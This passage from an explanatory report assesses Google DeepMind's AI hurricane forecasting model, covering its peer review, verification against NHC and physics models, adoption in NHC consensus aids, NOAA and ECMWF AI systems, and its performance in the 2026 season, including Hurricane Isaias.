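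The researchers expanded their conclusion and removed the claim that the model had "overcome" a long-standing challenge. They also wrote that cyclone forecasting remained a fertile field for AI research. The referee replied that this missed the point, because much of the research at risk makes little or no use of AI.

In their final reply, the researchers said they needed stronger evidence to make firm statements about the future of research without AI, and that the limitations they described left room for other approaches. The 2025 results support the referee's concern better than that reply does, because HAFS predicted intensity more accurately than GDMI at longer lead times in the eastern Pacific. This is a specific reason to keep developing physics models.

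### How independent the evidence is

Nine of the paper's 32 authors come from outside Google's teams: four from NHC, three from CIRA and two from the UK Met Office. They include Kate Musgrave and James Franklin, who had assessed the model publicly before the paper came out, and John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who wrote NHC's verification report with Brad Reinhart and Philippe Papin. Reinhart and Papin did not co-author the paper.

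Such partnerships are common when an agency tests a new model, and the forecasters' knowledge probably improved the study, but their praise isn't independent. The figures are easier to trust because NHC applied scoring rules it had used for years and published a report in which the official forecast did better than the model on several measures. Brian McNoldy, who is not a co-author of the paper, made a preliminary chart that showed a similar five-day Atlantic track error.

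Another problem is that the best tracks supplied both the storm data for training and the standard for scoring. The training and test years don't overlap, so the model wasn't trained on the tracks used to score it, but it could still have learned the habits of the analysts who produce them.

Analysts might tend to estimate the wind 5 knots too low in a certain kind of storm because satellites observe such storms poorly. A model trained on their records would learn to predict the lower value, and would score well if the analysts made the same error the next year. A physics model that predicted the true wind would be scored as 5 knots too high. Some of Google's advantage over HAFS on intensity could come from this effect, though nobody has measured how much.

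The effect should be smaller for tracks, since satellites usually show where a hurricane's centre is. It also can't explain the model's results against NHC's own forecasters, who know the analysts' habits at least as well as the model has learned them. Scoring forecasts only for storms that aircraft had measured would be a useful test, because analysts rely less on judgment when they have direct measurements.

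### What the open release lets outsiders test

The referees approved the paper without being able to rerun the complete model on their own computers. During the review, the researchers supplied the tracker, some other code and access to the model through a public Google online service for developers. They promised to release the rest on publication and did so in August 2026.

Hugging Face hosts an adapted copy of the model in three versions, trained on data up to the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively. Outsiders can use them to repeat the tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025, each with a version that was not trained on that year's storms. Outsiders also need Google's original code, because the adapted copy leaves out the tracker. Google recommends a later model, WeatherNext 2, for new projects, but checking the 2025 results requires WeatherNext Cyclones, which produced those forecasts.

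Researchers could use these versions to answer several of the referees' questions. They could compare single Google forecasts with single HAFS forecasts, count missed storms and false alarms, and test how well the model predicts storm formation. They could also see how much the forecasts change when the starting weather is slightly different, which Google's ensemble doesn't show.

The work would take a lot of computing. In Hugging Face's example, computing one six-hour forecast step took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor. A five-day forecast has 20 steps, so an ensemble of 50 forecasts would take nearly 27 hours for a single starting time. A modern graphics processor is much faster, but a full season has hundreds of starting times.

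To see what forecasters received in 2025, outsiders need the forecasts that Google published at the time, including those from the original tracker, because rerunning the model can't replace that record. Checking the training is harder still, because it would mean repeating weeks of work on specialised chips. It is simpler to test the version trained on data through 2024 on the storms of 2026, which had not happened when its developers trained it.

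## What weather agencies said and did about adopting AI forecasts

NHC treated Google's model as one more source of guidance. In 2026 it added the model to some of its consensus aids, continued to use physics models and left the official forecast to its forecasters. NOAA, its parent agency, and the European centre ECMWF also run their own AI weather models.

### Why NHC says it will keep its forecasters

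Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer, told the National Weather Service that the answer to whether AI will eventually replace human forecasters is "a resounding 'no'". Hogsett said that no model will ever be perfect, that new ones are arriving faster than at any time in Hogsett's career, and that someone has to understand each one's strengths and weaknesses before the public can rely on the result. John Cangialosi, a senior hurricane specialist at NHC, told Freedman that this was the fastest period of change in 20 years on the job. Cangialosi still expected AI to replace neither physics models nor forecasters, because AI models make mistakes like every other method.

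The fact that models make mistakes is a weak argument on its own, because forecasters make them too. In 2025 the official track forecasts had larger average errors than GDMI, the adjusted average of Google's ensemble, at most lead times in both oceans. An agency that cared only about average track error could have done slightly better by publishing GDMI's track unchanged.

The case for human forecasters in 2025 was stronger on intensity. They beat GDMI at every lead time in the eastern Pacific and predicted rapid intensification better than the models did. They also had a clear advantage in 12-hour forecasts, for which fresh measurements of the storm matter most.

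Dan Brown, NHC's operations division chief, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm can calculate the probability of a track but doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. This is true of Google's model, but it may not stay true of AI in general. Hogsett and Santos describe an experimental AI tool, developed by researchers at Colorado State University and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, that uses aircraft measurements to map a storm's surface winds. NHC had the tool's output for several storms in 2025, including Melissa.

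GDMI's scores also depend partly on forecasters, who decide whether a cyclone exists and where its centre is. NHC's software then moves Google's track to that position. The 2025 results therefore don't show how well the model would do without people, but they leave open whether an agency needs a person to choose the track once an analyst has located the storm.

NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that after that choice, forecasters provide continuity from one advisory to the next and translate the forecast into the hazards people need to pay attention to. Track and intensity scores don't measure either job. A perfect forecast of the storm's centre would not have been enough for someone in Haiti during Melissa, who needed to know about flash floods far from the eye.

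The case for keeping physics models is easier to test. HAFS predicted intensity better than GDMI at long lead times in the eastern Pacific, and Google's model needs ECMWF's physics-based analysis to start. NHC's plans for 2026 included an experimental HAFS ensemble, which would let forecasters compare two ensembles instead of comparing Google's average with single HAFS runs. NOAA also planned to feed measurements from small drones into HAFS for the first time that year, according to its *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026).

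### Google's model in the consensus aids

Brown told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that NHC added the Google model to some of its track and intensity consensus aids in 2026, but did not name the aids. In April, CIRA's *New Publication* (2026) described work to rebuild both the simple averages and HCCA, the weighted consensus, around the model's good results. HCCA is therefore a likely candidate, though the public statements don't confirm it.

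During Melissa, NHC's forecasters often placed the official track between HCCA and GDMI, which is Google's model. If HCCA now gives Google's model 30% of its weight, a track halfway between the two gives that model 65%, with 50% coming directly and 15% through HCCA. That weight may be justified, but it is larger than an even split suggests. Agreement between HCCA and GDMI would also be weaker evidence than it was in 2025, because an error in Google's model would shift both tracks in the same direction.

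NHC also wanted the forecasts to arrive more reliably than those from some AI models had in 2025. Hogsett and Santos list better timeliness among Google's updates for 2026, so that forecasters could use the model in every six-hour cycle. Timeliness matters more for a consensus than for an individual forecaster, because if a heavily weighted model is missing from one cycle and returns in the next, the consensus can shift even though no model has changed its forecast.

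By August 2026, forecasters were using the model for routine storms as well as dangerous ones. On 25 August, Iselle was a weakening 50-knot storm in the eastern Pacific. As a cyclone loses its tall thunderstorms, winds near the surface steer it more than winds higher up, and the National Hurricane Center expected this to turn Iselle more directly west. The model forecasts had shifted south, and the forecaster moved the official track south too, placing it closest to the Google model's average track.

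### What NHC does with 1,000 forecasts

The larger ensemble that Google introduced for 2026 is most useful for questions that an average track can't answer, such as whether a storm will form. NHC's Tropical Weather Outlook gives the chance that a cyclone will form within two days and within seven. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the seven-day chances in 2025 were generally reliable but somewhat too low at the lower end of the scale.

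NHC's staff have built experimental tools that use up to thousands of AI forecasts to estimate the chance that a tropical cyclone will form. One version shows the chances inside ellipses on a map, and another calculates the chance near each point. Hogsett and Santos show an example for 19 October 2025, two days before Melissa formed, in which 1,000 Google forecasts gave a high chance of formation. The example is encouraging, though developers usually choose a successful case for a slide. In a second example, from 30 March 2026, the tool marked four areas with a chance above 5%. Hogsett and Santos noted that NHC had not yet scored the forecasts.

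The second use is in wind-speed probabilities, which give the chance of strong winds at particular places. NHC's present method, which dates from 2006, generates 1,000 simulated versions of a storm by adding track and intensity errors, drawn from the previous five years, to the official forecast. Two storms with the same official forecast therefore get similar ranges of simulated outcomes, even if model forecasts differ much more for one storm than for the other.

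The planned replacement would take those variations from ensembles and AI models, so that the spread would depend on the particular storm. It would also calculate winds on a 5 km grid instead of a 50 km one and add probabilities for gusts. Hogsett and Santos give the following timetable:

- 2026: NHC evaluates the new system internally.
- 2027: the public can see an experimental version.
- 2028: the system becomes operational.

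The existing method was due to get some improvements in 2026, including smoother tracks and the forecaster's own predictions of storm size, but not the AI-based spread. NHC was thus much quicker to give its forecasters Google's average than to build the ensemble into a product that emergency managers use.

The changes the National Hurricane Center (NHC) announced to its public products for 2026 did not include an AI forecast. The forecast cone became 4 to 8% narrower at most lead times in the Atlantic, and its five-day circle shrank from 213 to 200 nautical miles. The new circles are based on five seasons, of which only 2025 includes official forecasts made with Google's model. If NHC keeps the same method, the 2030 cone will be the first based entirely on seasons in which forecasters had AI guidance.

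### NOAA's own AI models

In December 2025 NOAA put three AI-based systems into regular service. AI-GFS makes a single global forecast, like the physics-based GFS. AI-GEFS is an ensemble, and HGEFS combines that ensemble with the older physics-based one, GEFS.

ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that AI-GEFS has 31 members and needs 9% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart. In early tests it extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours. That figure is for weather forecasts in general, so it can't be compared directly with the day of lead time that Google reports for cyclones. Local 10 cites a NOAA estimate that AI-GFS uses 0.3% of the computing power of the GFS.

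NOAA's test results are a reason for agencies to keep their physics ensembles despite these savings. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the combined 62-member system consistently outperformed both the AI ensemble and the physics ensemble (GEFS) alone. Running both takes about 9% more computing than running GEFS by itself, and lets NOAA benefit from two kinds of model with different errors.

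NOAA has been more cautious about using AI to forecast hurricanes. Its administrator, Neil Jacobs, said in the NOAA announcement that the models improve forecasts of large-scale weather and tropical tracks, but made no such claim about intensity. Hogsett and Santos wrote that AI-GFS, which NOAA already runs operationally, "shows promise" for Atlantic tracks and that NHC would keep evaluating it in 2026.

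According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, NOAA's ensemble is also based on a Google DeepMind model, the earlier GraphCast, which NOAA trained further on its own analyses. NOAA starts the ensemble members from the varied initial states of GEFS. It can therefore run the system every day without a delivery from Google or an analysis from ECMWF, which it can't do with GDMI.

### ECMWF's correction and the Met Office's partnership

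ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast storms as far too weak. In the centre's experiments, leaving out the last stage of training reduced this problem but made general weather forecasts less accurate. Maier-Gerber and colleagues instead built a second system, AIFS-TC, without changing AIFS. It predicts the error in each AIFS intensity forecast and corrects for it.

The correction has two parts. One applies decision trees, which sort cases by a series of thresholds, to quantities such as the storm's predicted track and strength. The other uses a neural network to find patterns in the predicted wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. The researchers trained both on storms from 2016 to 2024 and gave extra weight to cases of rapid intensification. They kept the 2025 storms for the test.

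In 2025 the uncorrected model predicted winds nearly 29 knots too weak on average, and the correction reduced this bias to about 2 knots. It also reduced the average error to around 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's model. For storms that intensified rapidly, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23, though all the systems still underestimated some of the strongest peaks.

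The *Nature* referee had asked why Google's model had to learn weather and cyclones together. ECMWF's correction, which works from finished weather forecasts, matched Google's accuracy on the 2025 storms. Joint training therefore doesn't seem necessary for a good intensity forecast, though it may have other advantages.

ECMWF had not yet put the correction into real-time service when it published these results in August 2026. The researchers planned to do so and to test it with specialist forecasters in member states such as France. They had trained it on single AIFS forecasts, but they also showed a prototype applied to the AI ensemble for Hurricane Fausto in July. If it works as well on live ensembles, forecasters will have a second AI system, run by a public body, that predicts both track and intensity well.

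The UK Met Office's part is less well documented. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) names it as a partner, and two of its staff co-wrote the *Nature* paper. This shows the Met Office worked on the research, but it is weaker evidence of adoption than NHC's decision to change its consensus aids.

### Depending on a private supplier

NHC can't inspect or repair Google's live system as it could a model run by its own agency, and it doesn't decide when the model changes. It does help Google with training data, scoring and output formats, and Brennan told Meszaros that NHC staff regularly send Google feedback. Without the text of the agreement between NHC and Google, outsiders can't tell whether Google has to keep supplying forecasts, or how much notice it would have to give before stopping.

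Frequent updates are a less obvious problem. Google replaced the tracker during the 2025 season and enlarged the ensemble for 2026. By September 2026, its public website was showing forecasts from an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3. Michael Lowry, however, considers this speed one of AI's main attractions, because physics models usually change at most once a year.

Forecasters and weighted consensus aids both use a model's past errors to determine how much weight to give it. The drawback of a new version is that those errors came from the old one. Google can reduce the problem by running each new version on past storms, as it did before the 2025 season, but forecasters still need time to learn where the new version fails.

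If GDMI became unavailable, NHC forecasters would still have NOAA's and ECMWF's AI systems and all the physics models. Their track forecasts would lose some accuracy, and until ECMWF's correction is in service, they would also lack the AI model with the best record on intensity. The consensus aids would still work, although NHC might have to recalculate their weights.

Hogsett led the introduction of AI models at NHC, then founded HurriLab, a weather technology company that launched in June 2026. NHC now has to compete with private employers for people who understand both hurricanes and machine learning.

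### What the open release changes

When Google DeepMind released the code and trained networks in August 2026, it said agencies could use them for operational forecasting as well as research. An agency can now run its own copy of WeatherNext Cyclones even if Google ends its service, and can adapt the model to local needs, much as NOAA adapted GraphCast.

A copy of the model would gradually become outdated unless an agency retrained it, and training is the expensive part. The latest version on Hugging Face was trained on data up to the end of 2024, which doesn't include Melissa or the record Pacific season of 2026. ECMWF also sometimes changes the physics model behind its analyses, and a network trained on the old analyses may perform less well with the new ones. The August release included WeatherNext 2, a later general weather model, but not the experimental WeatherNext 3.

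The released model still depends on a weather centre's analysis and on public agencies' storm records, so cuts at US weather agencies matter as much for an AI model as for a physics model. Even if Lowry is right to doubt that missing data caused the poor GFS forecasts of 2025, fewer balloon or aircraft measurements would make ECMWF's analysis less accurate, and Google's model has no other source of information about the current atmosphere. To measure the effect, researchers would have to remove some observations, produce new analyses and run the AI model from those. Anyone can do the last step with the released networks, but only a weather centre is equipped for the first two.

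Access to AI forecasting has become more equal but is still far from equal. Anyone can look at Google's forecasts on Weather Lab, and a small weather service can run the compact, less accurate model for free. To produce its own 1,000 forecasts, a service would need about as many chips as the 256 Google uses, or would have to wait much longer.

Experience with a forecast model is harder to share than its code. NHC has published a season of scores for GDMI in the two oceans the center covers, and it has specialists who know the alternatives. Countries in its region benefit through its official forecast, as Jamaica did during Hurricane Melissa. A weather service on the Indian Ocean would have to test for itself how well GDMI works there, where the storm records used for training are poorer.

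### The 2026 season up to September

A very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather patterns around the world, made the 2026 hurricane season very different from 2025's. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, compared with an average of seven. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific. Ten of them became hurricanes, including eight major hurricanes, twice the average.

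*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) includes preliminary figures from James Franklin for storms up to 6 September. In these figures, GDMI's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. In the final 2025 figures for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific together, they were only about 6% more accurate at five days.

Much of that increase may come from where the storms were. In 2025, GDMI's five-day forecasts led by 22% in the eastern Pacific but were slightly behind in the Atlantic. A season with most of its activity in the Pacific would therefore produce a larger combined lead even if the model had not improved. The 2026 figures confirm that GDMI is very good in the Pacific, but they are weaker evidence about its five-day Atlantic forecasts, which were its weakest track result in 2025.

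GDMI's lead over NHC did not shrink, even though forecasters now had a full season's record to justify following the model more closely. Forecasters' caution about sudden changes to the official forecast may explain part of the gap. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September, GDMI had much smaller track errors than NHC, but its early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones did.

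GDMI's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA's were the most accurate. If HCCA included Google's model by then, the result supports NHC's decision to blend models, since HCCA's bias corrections could have reduced GDMI's consistent errors. Franklin's figures left out both ECMWF's physics model and its AI model, so GDMI ranked first on track among fewer models than were available in 2025.

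The season was also a partial test of how the model performs in unusual conditions. The eastern and central Pacific together set a record of 359.5 for accumulated cyclone energy, a measure of how strong storms are and how long they last. The previous record was 318, set in 2018. GDMI did well in the part of the season that Franklin had scored by September.

But a record season can consist of storms that are not individually unusual. The most intense, Hurricane Polo, had a central pressure of 892 millibars, the second lowest on record in the eastern Pacific. Hurricane Patricia set the record in 2015, within the period covered by the model's training data, so the model had been trained on a stronger storm than Polo. It is unknown how well it would forecast a hurricane more intense than any in that data.

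### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026 and the first to hit the United States since NHC adopted AI models. It became a hurricane on 7 October. Its winds peaked at about 105 knots and were about 90 knots when it came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October. AFP reported that a week before the storm formed, Google's model had shown that it might develop.

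Physics models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would make landfall farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. AI models correctly favoured a stronger, faster storm heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported an analysis by HurriLab, Hogsett's company, that compared the ensembles using the fair energy score. This score is a version of the fair CRPS, the formula used to train Google's model, for distances between positions on a map. It removes the advantage an ensemble gets from having more members.

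For this storm, Google's ensembles scored best at every lead time. ECMWF's AI ensemble came next, followed by NOAA's. The American and European physics ensembles were far behind, with track errors more than double the five-year average. The AI systems came from three different organisations, although NOAA's and Google's have some common origins.

More than three days ahead, Google's model also predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics ensembles predicted it at least 24 hours too late. If forecasters had relied entirely on a model that predicted landfall 24 hours too late, and no later information had corrected them, they would have issued a hurricane warning only 12 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrived, instead of the usual 36.

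On the morning of 7 October, forecasters moved the official track east but kept it west of both GDMI and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). As with Humberto a year earlier, they moved only part of the way towards Google's track. This time the official track was slightly too far west, since the storm made landfall at the eastern end of the range. The choice was reasonable while many physics models still pointed west, and moving all the way would have made the forecast for a long stretch of coast depend on the AI models.

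Brown later said that AI models seem good at quickly picking up changes in complicated steering winds, but has also said that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next. Forecasters can't at first tell a correct early change from a false alarm. Isaias is a reason to trust such a change sooner when several AI models agree on it, but it is only one storm.

Google's model did less well on intensity, and Brennan told Meszaros that NHC's blended forecast was better at predicting how strong Isaias would be. This matches the season's figures up to September, in which GDMI had the most accurate track forecasts and a blend had the most accurate intensity forecasts.

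As of mid-October, Franklin's preliminary figures still showed GDMI's track forecasts to be more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. NHC published its final scores for 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its final scores for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027.
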